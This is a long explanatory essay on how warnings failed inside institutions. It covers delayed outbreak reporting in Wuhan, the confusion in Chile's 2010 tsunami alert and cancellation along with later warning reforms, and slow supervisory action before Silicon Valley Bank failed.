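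Zhong, a respiratory specialist who had become famous during SARS, did not rely on the officials. He asked local doctors beforehand whether hospital staff had fallen ill. His team reached its conclusion within two days.

### Where the reports stopped

Some doctors in Wuhan may not have known that the category of unexplained pneumonia existed. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes how trained officers checked every admission at two hospitals in Anhui province for three months in 2016. Of 2,619 patients with acute respiratory infections, 335 met the criteria for unexplained pneumonia, and the hospitals reported none of them. The officers held 307 interviews with the responsible doctors to find out why. In 76% of the interviews the doctor had not known about the system, and in 53% the doctor had not understood the criteria. None of the 37 doctors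 at the general hospital had heard of the system, but just over half had at the other hospital, which specialised in infectious diseases and had treated bird flu. National training on the system had stopped in 2008.

This could well explain the first half of December 2019 in Wuhan, but not the end of the month. By then, doctors at several hospitals had recognised that something was wrong and told their local disease control offices.

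Doctors in the Anhui interviews rarely mentioned the workload of reporting, and only one of 307 answers was that the procedure was too complex. But most of the doctors had never used it. Wei Peng, a doctor at a fever clinic in Wuhan, told the South China Morning Post, "There is no gain for you if you report." A report meant collecting samples, helping investigators and moving the patient to isolation, and 76% of the cases with a recorded outcome between 2004 and March 2013 ended without a clear diagnosis.

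The public health offices had a workload problem too. Xiang and colleagues estimate that if hospitals had reported every patient who met the criteria, there would have been hundreds of thousands of reports a year, far more than laboratories and investigators could handle. The surge of 2013 had strained them within weeks, and the authorities brought the expert committees back. Some provinces limited their workload by testing patients first and reporting mainly those who tested positive. This is the most likely reason that 74% of reported patients in Jiangsu had H7N9 in 2013, compared with 4% in neighbouring Shanghai. Only one of the 335 Anhui cases reached the local disease control centre. The patient's sample tested negative for influenza, and nobody entered the case in the national system.

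That habit is reasonable when the danger is a known virus, but a new virus won't show up on any existing test, so this kind of screening removes the cases the category was meant to catch. Hospitals and offices in Wuhan may have begun with their usual routine of telephoning, testing and waiting for the pathogen to be identified. By the end of December, laboratories had all but identified it, but the cases still were not entered in the reporting system.

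Shen puts the blame partly on hospital heads, who had to approve any report and who took instructions from the city health commission. The 2013 figures give this some support, since reports soared when committees no longer blocked them, although fear of H7N9 must have contributed. But in Wuhan the hospitals did tell the local offices, so local officials knew of cases that hospital heads kept out of the database. From January, approval had to come from higher up. An official from a district disease control centre told Wuhan Central Hospital to "report only after superiors had notified us", according to the leaked report on which the NZ Herald article draws. Experts at hospital, district, city and provincial level had to examine a case before anyone could confirm it, which is four levels compared with the five superiors in the earlier calculation.

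The health commissions' loyalties explain more of the failure. Lv and colleagues describe how local health officials receive binding orders from the mayor and the party secretary, who control their careers, but only non-binding guidance from the health ministry. The national centre could not force hospitals to report. The law punished concealment and delay, but no rule set a penalty for failing to use the online system. Local health officials could therefore easily tell hospitals to email the city commission instead, and hospitals could safely comply.

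Yet the same arrangement was in place in 2013 and in November 2019, when the authorities warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. Local control makes it possible to withhold information, but someone still has to want to do so or misjudge the danger. This explanation also fits the weeks after 30 December less well, because the national authorities were involved by then. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories to stop testing samples and releasing results, apparently to keep the virus in properly equipped laboratories. The country's top leaders discussed the outbreak on 7 January.

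Two laws conflicted over who could warn the public. The infectious disease law gave that power to the National Health Commission and the provinces, while the emergency response law required governments at county level and above to issue warnings for their own areas. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on television that he could disclose information only with authorisation. But the conflict concerned public warnings, and neither law stopped a hospital from entering a case in the direct reporting system. Wuhan's health commission also published case numbers from 31 December, so it did not think it was barred from speaking. Hubei province and the National Health Commission clearly had the power to warn the public, and they too waited until 20 January.

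Wuhan's case reports in January closely followed the political calendar. The city gave no update during its own annual meetings and reported no new cases during the province's, and the count began to rise the day after the meetings ended. The timing looks suspicious, like the accident deaths that stopped just below the official ceilings. Wider testing could explain the rise, since Wuhan began testing for the virus on 10 January and extended the tests to all fever clinic patients on the 16th, two days before the jump. But it doesn't explain why the city did not announce the 100 or more suspected cases it knew about on 10 January. Local leaders' promotions depend heavily on keeping order, and the weeks of the annual meetings are a bad time for alarming news. The calendar explains little of the silence in December, though.

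### Three accounts of the same weeks

Shen saw the main problem as legal. No statute defined the threshold for a direct report, specified who had to make it or allowed doctors to bypass their superiors, and no law made the visiting experts responsible for a thorough investigation. Members of the second team said they had learned on arrival that the outbreak was a local matter and that they were there to help.

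Dali Yang, who has written a book on the outbreak, thinks the failure came later in the process. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, Yang (2026) writes that officials at the turn of the year had clinical reports, field investigations and several genome sequences, but interpreted them through a "narrow framework" that gave too much weight to animals at the market and too little to spread between people. The system's history makes this easy to understand. Its successes had been with bird flu, which people catch mostly from poultry and which had faded in 2013 after officials closed markets. Wuhan closed the seafood market on 1 January. Shao Yiming, a virologist at the national centre, told the magazine Caixin that the city's leaders seemed to have expected the outbreak to fade in the same way.

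The narrowed criteria then excluded evidence that could have contradicted that expectation. If only people with a link to the market could count as cases, every case would have one, and patients who had caught the virus elsewhere would not appear in the figures that might have changed officials' minds.

If Shen's account is right, clearer duties to report and investigate would have brought the warning forward, but if Yang's is right, faster reports would have reached people who were likely to misread them. The three weeks after 30 December support Yang's account, because Beijing knew about the outbreak by then and still did not warn the public. But the experts in those weeks were working with false answers and a restricted list of cases, which is closer to Shen's account. Yang does not treat the misreading as an innocent mistake, and he gives equal weight to the punishment of doctors and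 to officials' preference for stability over openness.

The white paper says that China acted immediately and reported promptly, and that its rules ensured "no withholding of information, under-reporting or delay" (quoted in CGTN's *White Paper 'Fighting COVID-19'*, 2020). The government did move quickly on some things. Its experts left for Wuhan within hours of the alert, the national centre isolated the virus by 7 January, and scientists shared the genome with the world on 12 January. But the claim about withholding is hard to reconcile with the 10 January meeting. Feng Zijian, a deputy director of the national centre, conceded that the direct reporting system had not come into use quickly. Liu noticed that the white paper never mentions the category for unexplained pneumonia. Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke in February 2020 of "confusion and disorder" in some places.

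Some critics allege a deliberate cover-up of a virus that officials knew to be deadly and highly contagious. Swaine found no clear proof of this in the open sources. He thinks that strict criteria, level-by-level approval and a reflexive aversion to unauthorised information might explain the delay better. He also suggests that the panic of 2003 had made officials want more certainty before they spoke.

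### What the delay cost

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities using smartphone data on movement between and within them. They estimated that China had about 114,000 cases by 29 February 2020, then reran the model with the same measures (travel restrictions, isolation of cases and less contact between people) starting earlier.

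| Measures start | Reduction in cases (middle half of simulations) | Cases left, approximately | Cities affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they did | | 114,000 | 308 |
| One week earlier | 66% (50–82%) | 39,000 | 192 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% (81–90%) | 16,000 | 130 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% (93–97%) | 6,000 | 61 |

Zhong's research group estimated separately that acting five days earlier would have halved the number of infections. The two results agree closely. An epidemic that doubles every five days grows by a factor of 2.6 in a week, so starting one week earlier would prevent about 62% of cases, two weeks 86%, and three weeks 95%. Both estimates depend mainly on how fast the virus was spreading early on, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. With cases doubling every five days, each day of waiting made the eventual outbreak about 15% larger.

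The percentages measure the effect of acting late, and late reporting was only one reason for the delay. On 2 January, three weeks before Wuhan was closed, the city knew of about 44 cases. Few governments would have sealed off a city over so few, however quickly the reports had arrived. But Lai and colleagues found that detecting and isolating patients early prevented more infections than either travel restrictions or reduced contact, and a city can detect and isolate patients without a lockdown. They warn that their model may miss mild infections because it used data on patients with symptoms, and that they can't rule out other causes, such as the weather, for part of the decline.

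### The laws of 2025

China's health ministry published a draft revision of the infectious disease law in October 2020, but the legislature did not pass it until 30 April 2025. It took effect that September. A new law on public health emergencies passed on 12 September 2025 and took effect in November. Yang attributes part of the delay to the zero-Covid policy, under which the government preferred celebrating its success to examining the first weeks of the outbreak.

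The revised law allows officials to apply the strictest control measures to an outbreak of unknown cause. In 2020 that step came only on 20 January, when the central government added the new disease to the official list. Both laws forbid anyone to conceal, delay or interfere with a report. The emergencies law also introduces a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report in good faith from some or all penalties. The city of Beijing had adopted one in 2020 for anyone whose report turned out to be false but was not malicious.

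A notice of November 2025 requires provincial authorities to take reports from the public through telephone hotlines, websites and social media accounts. Since February 2026, rewards have been available to the first to report a major outbreak. Hospitals must also tell their local disease control centres about abnormal signs, such as a rise in visits to fever clinics, without waiting for a diagnosis.

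These rules address several of the failures in Wuhan, but not all. The old law already punished concealment and delay, so the new ban on interference will matter only if somebody enforces it against a city's leaders while an outbreak is still small. Hospitals still send unusual signals to local centres, as they did by telephone in December 2019. The immunity might not have covered Li, who warned his classmates but did not report to any authority. With the public also sending in reports, laboratories may face the overload that led the authorities to restore the expert committees after 2013. Lv and colleagues had suggested a different reform in 2021, connecting the system to hospitals' diagnostic records so that it could detect outbreaks automatically and giving national health officials binding authority over reporting.

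Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled the outbreak in Wuhan, because it now has a stronger national disease control agency, more sources of information and clearer powers to act. He has doubts about the officials who would have to use these powers. The new agency's own rules require it to uphold the Communist Party's leadership, and local leaders still have a strong interest in keeping bad news quiet to protect their careers. He thinks a law forbidding them to interfere with reports can't remove their reasons for doing so. He is least confident about the first days of an outbreak, when nobody is sure what the disease is and an official who raises the alarm may still be punished.

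## Tsunami warnings lost between agencies

An official in Wuhan could wait a day for another laboratory result, but after an earthquake close to an inhabited coast, the first tsunami wave may arrive within 15 minutes. Every step from detection to public warning has to happen before then.

### How a tsunami warning is made

A large undersea earthquake can lift or drop a stretch of seabed and the water above it, which starts a tsunami. The earthquake's vibrations travel through rock at several kilometres a second, while the tsunami crosses the deep ocean at roughly the speed of an airliner and slows down in shallow water. Seismometers therefore register the earthquake before the wave arrives, and a warning centre uses that time to estimate the earthquake's position, depth and magnitude. A computer can then work out when the wave will reach each port, because its speed depends almost entirely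 on the depth of the water, but the wave's height is much harder to predict.

Sea-level gauges in harbours and pressure sensors on the ocean floor show whether a wave exists. A national agency uses these readings to decide whether to raise, keep or cancel the warning, and local authorities sound the sirens and evacuate the shore. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sends its estimates to national agencies around the Pacific, which decide what to tell their own public.

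The time available for a warning depends on distance from the earthquake. After the Chilean earthquake of 27 February 2010, the first wave took about 15 minutes to reach the town of Constitución, 27 to reach the port of Valparaíso and 51 to reach the Juan Fernández islands. It took about 15 hours to reach Hawaii and 22 to reach northern Japan. Close to the earthquake, a gauge registers the first wave only as it comes ashore, so the first warning has to rely on magnitude alone. Early estimates of magnitude are often too low for the largest earthquakes. In 2010 the Hawaii centre first estimated the magnitude at 8.5, raised it to 8.6 after 71 minutes and reached the final 8.8 after more than two hours. An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 releases almost three times as much energy as one of 8.5.

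### Chile, 27 February 2010

Two Chilean agencies shared the job of warning the public. The navy's hydrographic service judged whether there was a tsunami, and the National Emergency Office, part of the interior ministry, passed warnings on to regional officials, the police and the population. The fullest chronology comes from *Figueroa/FISCO DE CHILE, CONSEJO DE DEFENSA DEL ESTADO* (30º Juzgado Civil de Santiago, 2022), a civil court judgment in a suit by relatives of people who died on Juan Fernández. *27 February 2010 Chile Earthquake and Tsunami Event* (Aliaga, Yamamoto and Mosquera, 2010), a review for UNESCO, gives the times of the Hawaii bulletins. *8 charged with negligence after calling off 2010 Chilean tsunami warning* (Bodzin, 2012) gives the prosecutors' version, and *Chilean navy accepts responsibility for untimely warning on tsunami* (MercoPress, 2010) reports the president's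 telephone call. Most of the wave times are approximate.

| Local time | At sea | In the offices |
|---|---|---|
| 03:34 | Magnitude 8.8 earthquake | |
| 03:46 | | The Hawaii centre issues a warning for Chile and Peru |
| 03:48–03:54 | First waves reach Pichilemu, Constitución, San Antonio and Talcahuano | The navy radios an alert to the emergency office (03:51) |
| 04:01 | First wave reaches Valparaíso | |
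| 04:07 | | The navy sends the alert again, by fax |
| 04:25 | First wave reaches Juan Fernández | |
| 04:40 | Second wave reaches Juan Fernández | |
| 04:45 | | A deputy minister says on television that there is no possibility of a tsunami |
| 05:10 | | The navy cancels its alert |
| 05:15–05:20 | Fourth wave reaches Constitución | The president telephones the navy |
| 05:30 | Second wave reaches Talcahuano | The emergency office rules out a tsunami |
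| 06:00–06:40 | Two more waves reach Talcahuano | Neither agency passes on the reports of waves it has received since 05:00 |
| 08:52 | | The navy issues an alert |

The earthquake and tsunami together killed 523 people, at least 156 of them in the tsunami, according to AFP's *Chile to prosecute workers over lack of tsunami warning* (2012). A better official warning could not have saved them all, because the Hawaii bulletin reached the navy only a minute or two before the first wave reached Constitución. But people there had felt the earthquake, and under the emergency office's own guidance for coastal towns, officials were to evacuate the coast without waiting for instruments if an earthquake knocked people off their feet and brought down walls. Some port captains did sound the alarm, and the defence minister said afterwards that this may have saved thousands of lives, according to CTV News.

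On Juan Fernández, by contrast, nobody had felt the earthquake, according to the state's lawyers. The islands lie more than 670 km from the mainland. The islanders therefore depended on a warning, which the authorities had 51 minutes to send. Sixteen people died there.

### Two meanings of "alert"

At 03:51 the duty officer at the navy's service, Lieutenant Mario Andina, radioed the emergency office that there was a "tsunami alert in progress". The operator acknowledged the call and asked for the information by fax. Andina's team ran a program to calculate arrival times, prepared the form and sent it at 04:07. In the sixteen minutes between the radio call and the written warning, the wave reached Talcahuano and Valparaíso.

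The written version was also weaker. According to MercoPress, the navy wrote that the earthquake could generate a tsunami and added, "It is unknown whether this has already happened." According to Lavars in *Chile’s Tsunami and the Courtroom Battle*, Patricio Rosende, the deputy interior minister, read the fax at the emergency office and took it for a yellow alert. The office used green for ordinary watchfulness, yellow for an event that threatened to grow, and red for one that endangered lives and required every available resource. The navy used "alert" and "alarm", either of which should have started an evacuation of the coast.

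Rosende's mistake is understandable. The navy's word described how likely a tsunami was, while the colours indicated how much the authorities should do. A message that a tsunami is possible seems to call for less than a red alert, unless someone has decided in advance how likely a wave must be before people leave the shore.

It was also unclear who could choose the colour of an alert. Under the emergency office's manual, its warning centre proposed an alert and the national director or a regional governor declared it. But a criminal court later held that the shift chief, Osvaldo Malfanti, should have declared a red alert because he was the most senior person on duty when the fax arrived. He did not declare one or send the fax to anyone outside.

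Carmen Fernández, the office's director, at first denied it had received a warning and later said the fax was unreadable. A copy with the office's stamp shows that the fax arrived at 04:08. In the months after the disaster, a member of the parliamentary inquiry was still asking who had received the fax and who had seen it next, according to the minutes of the Cámara de Diputados (2010), the lower house of Chile's congress.

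The navy had a second route through its own ports. It sent the alert to 69 naval and maritime offices as well as the emergency office, but the earthquake had damaged the network and only eight of these 70 offices received it. The navy's service discovered this only two or three days later, because nobody had checked that the messages had arrived. One of the eight was the maritime authority in Valparaíso, which was responsible for telling Juan Fernández.

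The service's rules required it to use alternative lines if the main ones failed, and the island's police post had a working telephone. It handled eight calls between 03:52 and 04:22, six of them with mainland numbers. The state produced no evidence that the navy had tried to ring it. On 11 March, after another earthquake, an alert did reach the island, and a police officer testified that everyone was on high ground within five minutes. The 30º Juzgado Civil de Santiago relied on this when it concluded that the victims could have escaped in the 18 minutes between the fax and the first wave. The comparison slightly overstates the chance of escape in February, because by 11 March the islanders had every reason to run and may have been awake.

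Even a message that got through might have reached an office with no one on duty. According to Bodzin, prosecutors said the regional emergency offices had no night shift. The University of Chile's seismological service had none either, and it did not accurately locate the earthquake until about 05:30.

### Cancelling on the evidence of silent gauges

In a 13-minute television interview, Rosende told viewers that international organisations had already confirmed there was no danger. The Hawaii centre had just issued its second bulletin, which confirmed that instruments had detected a tsunami.

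Fernández testified that when she asked what the navy was saying, a member of her staff told her there was no likelihood of a tsunami, according to SIGWEB. Her lawyer said she had urged Rosende to raise the alert and he had replied that the navy had ruled out the risk. Rosende said in his defence that he could act only on what the specialists told him. But the navy's alert was in force throughout his interview. The accounts conflict too much to establish whether somebody at the navy had already voiced doubts informally or somebody at the emergency office had turned uncertainty into a denial.

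The navy cancelled the alert at 05:10, partly because the first estimates had placed the epicentre on land. But an epicentre marks only the point above which the rupture begins, and in an earthquake of this size the rupture extends for hundreds of kilometres. The Hawaii centre had also placed the epicentre inland, yet it issued a warning after 12 minutes because the magnitude was high enough.

The other reason, the navy told Aliaga and colleagues, was that it had seen no significant change at the gauges it monitored. The gauge at Talcahuano, the closest to the worst damage, transmitted data only once an hour, and it stopped after sending readings at 04:29 and 05:29. National Academies Press' *Response to the Chilean-Earthquake Generated Tsunami* lists measurements from the Hawaii centre, which put the sea 2.34 metres above normal at Talcahuano at 03:53 and 1.29 metres above normal at Valparaíso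 at 04:08. The navy may not have had these figures in front of it at 05:10, but by its own timeline it had received the second Hawaii bulletin 25 minutes earlier.

The gauge on Juan Fernández had shown a variation of about 20 cm, which Andina described as a minor event. According to the prosecutors, the tsunami tore the gauge away at 04:40. The state's lawyers later said that the gauges there, at Talcahuano and at San Antonio had all stopped working, and that only an earthquake and tsunami of this size could have caused it. If that is right, the lack of readings was a sign of a tsunami, but the navy had taken it to mean that the sea was calm.

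At 05:15 President Michelle Bachelet called the navy's service to ask whether she should keep the warning. According to a navy document obtained by the newspaper El Mercurio, she was told at 05:20, "The epicentre is on land, therefore there should be no tsunami". Admiral Edmundo González, the head of the navy, admitted on television three days later, "There was hesitation on our part." At 05:30 the emergency office publicly ruled out a tsunami, as the second wave was reaching Talcahuano. Both agencies received reports of waves from around the country between five and six o'clock, and prosecutors said that neither passed them to the government. Some coastal residents returned home after the earthquake and died there, AFP reported.

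The navy's alert had lasted 79 minutes. The Hawaii centre kept its warning for Chile and Peru in place for more than 17 hours, because a tsunami is a series of waves and the first is often not the largest. Cancelling a warning should therefore require stronger evidence than issuing one. At five in the morning, people were already awake and many were outdoors, so another two hours on high ground would have been little extra hardship.

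### Who answered for it

Prosecutors charged eight officials with negligent homicide in 2012. The court convicted Malfanti, the shift chief who had received the fax. Six others, among them Rosende, Fernández, Andina and the head of the navy's service, reached a settlement that a judge approved in April 2016. They agreed to pay 235 million pesos in compensation and another 10 million towards a seminar, without admitting guilt, according to Cooperativa (2016), a Chilean radio station. Relatives of the dead told the judge they opposed the deal. The prosecutor had defended it the day before, saying none of the accused was at risk of prison.

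The civil courts were harder on the state. One ordered it to pay $2.7 million to the families of 20 victims, according to AFP's *Chile ordered to pay $2.7 mn to 2010 tsunami victims* (2016). The Santiago Times reported that the Supreme Court rejected the state's appeal in another suit, brought by 74 people, and that the relatives received up to 30 million pesos (about $47,600) each.

The state's lawyers argued that judges were using information gathered over years to assess decisions made in the dark within minutes, that the officials were earthquake victims themselves, and that a red alert might have caused panic. The Supreme Court rejected part of this defence in *Sepúlveda Sepúlveda Ángel con Fisco de Chile* (2019). It held that a warning system exists for extraordinary events, so a great earthquake cannot excuse its failure. The hindsight objection is also weaker here than in many inquiries,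 because the navy's officers reached the right conclusion that night and then abandoned it.

The victims in the same case were camping on an island in Constitución, 150 metres from the mainland. The trial judge thought that an alert would not have been enough, because only a rescue could have saved them. Two navy men on duty at the harbour had refused to lend their boats, while local people brought several campers back in small private boats.

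A single conviction also explains only part of what went wrong. *Post-crisis analysis of an ineffective tsunami alert* finds interrelated signs of weakness in the alert system from before that night. Malfanti's conviction may well lead duty officers to forward every fax, but it does less to make ministers ask what an alert means before they deny it on television.

### First estimates that were too low

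In Chile, officials abandoned a sound estimate. Warnings can also fail when people act on a wrong estimate before a better one arrives.

On 26 December 2004 the Hawaii centre first estimated the magnitude of an earthquake off Sumatra at 8.0, when it was about 9.1. The waves took roughly two hours to reach the beaches of southern Thailand, and no official warning arrived before them. The Indian Ocean had no warning system like the Pacific's, so there was no established way to get even a correct estimate to the coast. The tsunami killed about 230,000 people around the ocean.

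In 2011 Japan had one of the best warning systems in the world. The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, and three minutes later the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a major tsunami warning, its highest level. It estimated the magnitude at 7.9 and forecast waves of 6 metres in Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima. The true magnitude was 9.0, which releases about 45 times as much energy. The agency's fast method underestimates the magnitude of the very largest earthquakes. A slower method should have corrected the figure within about 15 minutes, but the shaking exceeded the range of the instruments it needed.

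At 15:14, after offshore buoys registered a large wave, the agency raised its forecast to at least 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. Around 15:30 it raised the forecasts for Iwate and Fukushima to more than 10 metres. By then it was too late for some towns. The gauge at Ofunato, in Iwate, had measured at least 8 metres at 15:18.

The corrections also reached fewer people than the original forecast. Power cuts had shut off televisions, and many people had already decided whether to leave. Parts of the Iwate coast had sea walls about 10 metres high, so a forecast of 3 metres gave people behind them a reason to stay. The agency also announced early readings as small as 20 cm, which some people took to be the tsunami's full height. Nearly 16,000 people died in the disaster and about 2,500 are still missing. Nobody knows how many of them would have left if the first forecast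 had been higher.

In March 2013 the agency changed its rules for earthquakes that look larger than magnitude 8. It now bases its first warning on the largest earthquake thought possible in that area, and describes the expected waves as "huge" or "high" until it has a reliable magnitude and can give heights in metres. It also stopped publishing small early readings while a larger wave might still be coming, and instead reports only that it is observing a tsunami.

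The old forecast of 3 metres was wrong, and listeners had no way to tell how uncertain it was. The word "huge" describes the wave less precisely but makes it clearer what people should do. Some first warnings will be far too high, although the agency can usually lower them within about 15 minutes. Overestimates are much easier to correct than underestimates, because people who have moved to high ground can go home when the warning is lowered.

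### The cost of warning everyone

Warnings for the 2010 Chilean tsunami eventually covered more than 50 countries and territories. Fourteen of the countries that answered UNESCO's questionnaire had issued warnings and nine had evacuated parts of their coasts. Nobody died far from the epicentre, and in most places the waves were smaller than forecasters had expected.

"Failure to warn is not an option for us," Dai Lin Wang, an oceanographer at the Hawaii centre, told reporters. He also mentioned a problem that followed the 2004 disaster, that a centre will lose its credibility if its warnings keep coming to nothing. The centre and others in the Pacific also had an older reason for caution, a 1960 Chilean earthquake whose tsunami killed 61 people in Hawaii and 142 in Japan.

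In Hawaii the sirens sounded at 06:00, more than five hours before the first wave. Roads and businesses near the sea closed for the morning, ships left the harbours, and people queued for petrol and bottled water. Some sewage plants shut down, which later led to spills. Officials on Oahu and Kauai appear to have ordered the evacuation before the centre sent its first forecast of wave heights at 06:24. The first wave was still hours away, so they could have waited for the forecast. It was only half a metre for Honolulu but 2.5 metres for Hilo, which would have justified an evacuation there anyway.

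The centre's forecasts were more accurate than the headlines suggested. It forecast the full height of a wave from trough to crest, but the readings afterwards measured only the rise above normal sea level, which is about half as much. The table doubles the readings for a rough comparison. Its figures come from National Academies Press.

| Place in Hawaii | Forecast, trough to crest | Measured rise above normal | Measured rise, doubled |
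|---|---|---|---|
| Hilo | 2.5 m | about 1 m | about 2 m |
| Kahului | 2.2 m | 0.98 m | about 2 m |
| Nawiliwili | 0.9 m | 0.28 m | about 0.6 m |
| Kawaihae | 0.6 m | 0.52 m | about 1 m |

Three of the forecasts were too high and one was too low. Wilson (2010) thought that damage in California could reach several million dollars. In Japan, where hundreds of thousands of people had moved to higher ground, the sea flooded streets in the city of Kesennuma for about four hours. The Pacific-wide warning was therefore more an overestimate than a false alarm, although people who had evacuated may not have cared about the difference.

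Japan issued its highest warning for three northern coastal zones, but the largest wave Aliaga and colleagues list for the country was 1.0 metre. Japan did not lift its last advisory until more than 42 hours after the earthquake. In Australia, some people ignored the warnings or went to the beach to watch. The biggest waves arrived hours after the first was due, which made people doubt a correct forecast.

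Chile has since accepted the risk of unnecessary evacuations. When a magnitude 8.3 earthquake struck off central Chile in September 2015, the authorities ordered people away from the whole coast within minutes, and about a million moved. In July 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, Chile evacuated most of its Pacific coast for waves that did little damage. That was an easier test than 2010 or 2015, because the authorities had most of a day to prepare.

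## Bank supervisors who recorded problems and did not act in time

Bank supervisors usually have far more time to act than tsunami officers, because a badly run bank can stay open for years. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had told its directors months earlier that its risk management was not effective. An enforcement document they had spent more than seven months preparing was still a draft.

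### From an examiner's finding to an order

Three federal agencies and the state regulators supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, supervises the other state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve and California's regulator supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Its federal examiners worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of twelve regional Reserve Banks that examine banks on behalf of the Board of Governors in Washington.

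An examiner who notices a weakness can mention it as advice or record it as a formal finding. A May 2022 letter to Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve (2023) later published, describes a "matter requiring attention" as an important problem that the bank may fix over a reasonable period. A "matter requiring immediate attention" is urgent.

Supervisors also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), overall and on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it) and sensitivity to market risk. The system is called CAMELS, after the initials of these six areas.

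The table shows the steps for a Federal Reserve-supervised bank with more than $100 billion in assets. It draws on the Federal Reserve's own review of the failure and on *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Step | What it means for the bank | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Formal finding | It must fix the problem, soon or at once | Reserve Bank examiners, after a meeting to vet the finding |
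| Downgrade | A lower rating, which can restrict its business | Formally the Reserve Bank, in practice Board staff too, and the state regulator if the rating is a joint one |
| Informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding | It commits itself in writing to specific remedies | The Reserve Bank, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and the state regulator |
| Formal enforcement action | A written agreement, a cease-and-desist order or a fine | The Reserve Bank and Board staff |

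Federal Reserve guidance generally reserves informal action for banks rated 3 overall, and formal action for those rated 4 or 5. Examiners also weigh ten factors, including the number and seriousness of open findings. GAO's auditors noted that the guidance doesn't specify how many findings would justify the next step. The only firm trigger in law depends on capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had more capital than the average for its size.

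The Federal Reserve also has no deadline for complex enforcement actions. The OCC aims to present such an action within 180 days of starting the examination that prompted it, according to GAO's second *Bank Supervision* report (2024). Federal Reserve officials said they can't commit state regulators to a timetable. The delay at Silicon Valley Bank was not unique, since the Federal Reserve downgraded another large bank in June 2022 and did not place it under an informal action until April 2023, about ten months later.

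### Silicon Valley Bank, 2021 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. If rates rose and customers withdrew money, the bank would have to sell bonds at a loss, which would give uninsured customers good reason to withdraw before others did.

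The middle column of the table counts the findings that supervisors had issued by each date and that were still open when the bank failed. It leaves out findings that were open on those dates but closed before the failure. The counts come from a dated list in the supervision chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

| Date | Findings never resolved | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 7 | Issued urgent findings on computer systems and announced an enforcement action, which they then dropped |
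| May 2021 | 7 | Rated the bank 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| November 2021 | 15 | Issued six findings on liquidity, considered a downgrade and postponed the ratings |
| May 2022 | 18 | Issued urgent findings on the directors, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | 21 | Downgraded the bank to 3 overall and 2 for liquidity, and planned a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | 27 | Issued the only finding on interest-rate risk |
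| January 2023 | 31 | Discussed a lower rating for market risk |
| 10 March 2023 | 31 | California closed the bank, with the memorandum still in draft |

In February 2021 the San Francisco examiners wanted to lower Silicon Valley Bank's management rating to 3 and put the remedies for its computer problems into a memorandum of understanding. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how Board staff debated whether such findings were enough for a downgrade. After talking to California's officials, they all settled for monitoring the bank's progress. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers more bluntly that they held back because they thought policymakers would not support the action.

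That year the bank became large enough to move to a new team of examiners for large banks. In the autumn they considered rating the parent company's governance "Deficient-1", which would normally have led to an enforcement action. But their predecessors had rated the company satisfactory in July. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have the evidence to overturn a rating only a few months old, and postponed the new ratings by six months to examine the bank's governance first. The downgrade came on 17 August 2022 and was the first since at least 2017.

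By then the bank was failing its own liquidity stress test, a calculation of whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. The supervisors accepted the bank's view that the shortfall was "operational". The Federal Reserve's reviewers later concluded that the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding. The bank kept a satisfactory liquidity rating until it collapsed.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. The draft memorandum in the Federal Reserve's files is dated 10 March, the day the bank closed.

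### Waiting for the next examination

The reviewers described the supervision as "too deliberative", with staff who kept collecting evidence in a "consensus-driven environment". They recorded three delays. Supervisors postponed the 2021 ratings until they had examined governance. They held back a stronger message on liquidity because they planned to compare liquidity at several large banks in early 2023. Work on the memorandum slowed while officials considered whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it.

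Each wait was reasonable if the next examination was likely to settle the matter, but examinations are slow. The governance examination began on 14 March 2022, examiners sent their findings on 31 May, and the ratings that depended on them came out on 17 August. Another examination, of the bank's outside suppliers, took six months. Supervisors were judging the bank on evidence that took months to arrive, and it lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

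The number of people who had to agree and their relationship to one another made this worse. Board staff in Washington help decide a bank's ratings and also grade the Reserve Banks on how well they supervise. They rated San Francisco's work "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank. The reviewers thought this double role might lead Reserve Bank staff to defer to Board staff. Reserve Bank staff were in much the same position as the workers in Prendergast's model, who gain by agreeing with their supervisor.

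GAO put more weight on the vague procedures and recommended clearer ones with measurable criteria. Federal Reserve officials accepted the recommendation but said detailed criteria could leave examiners too little room to deal with new risks. Most of the bank's examiners had told GAO that the procedures were already clear, though one wanted guidance on what to do when a bank fixes only part of a problem.

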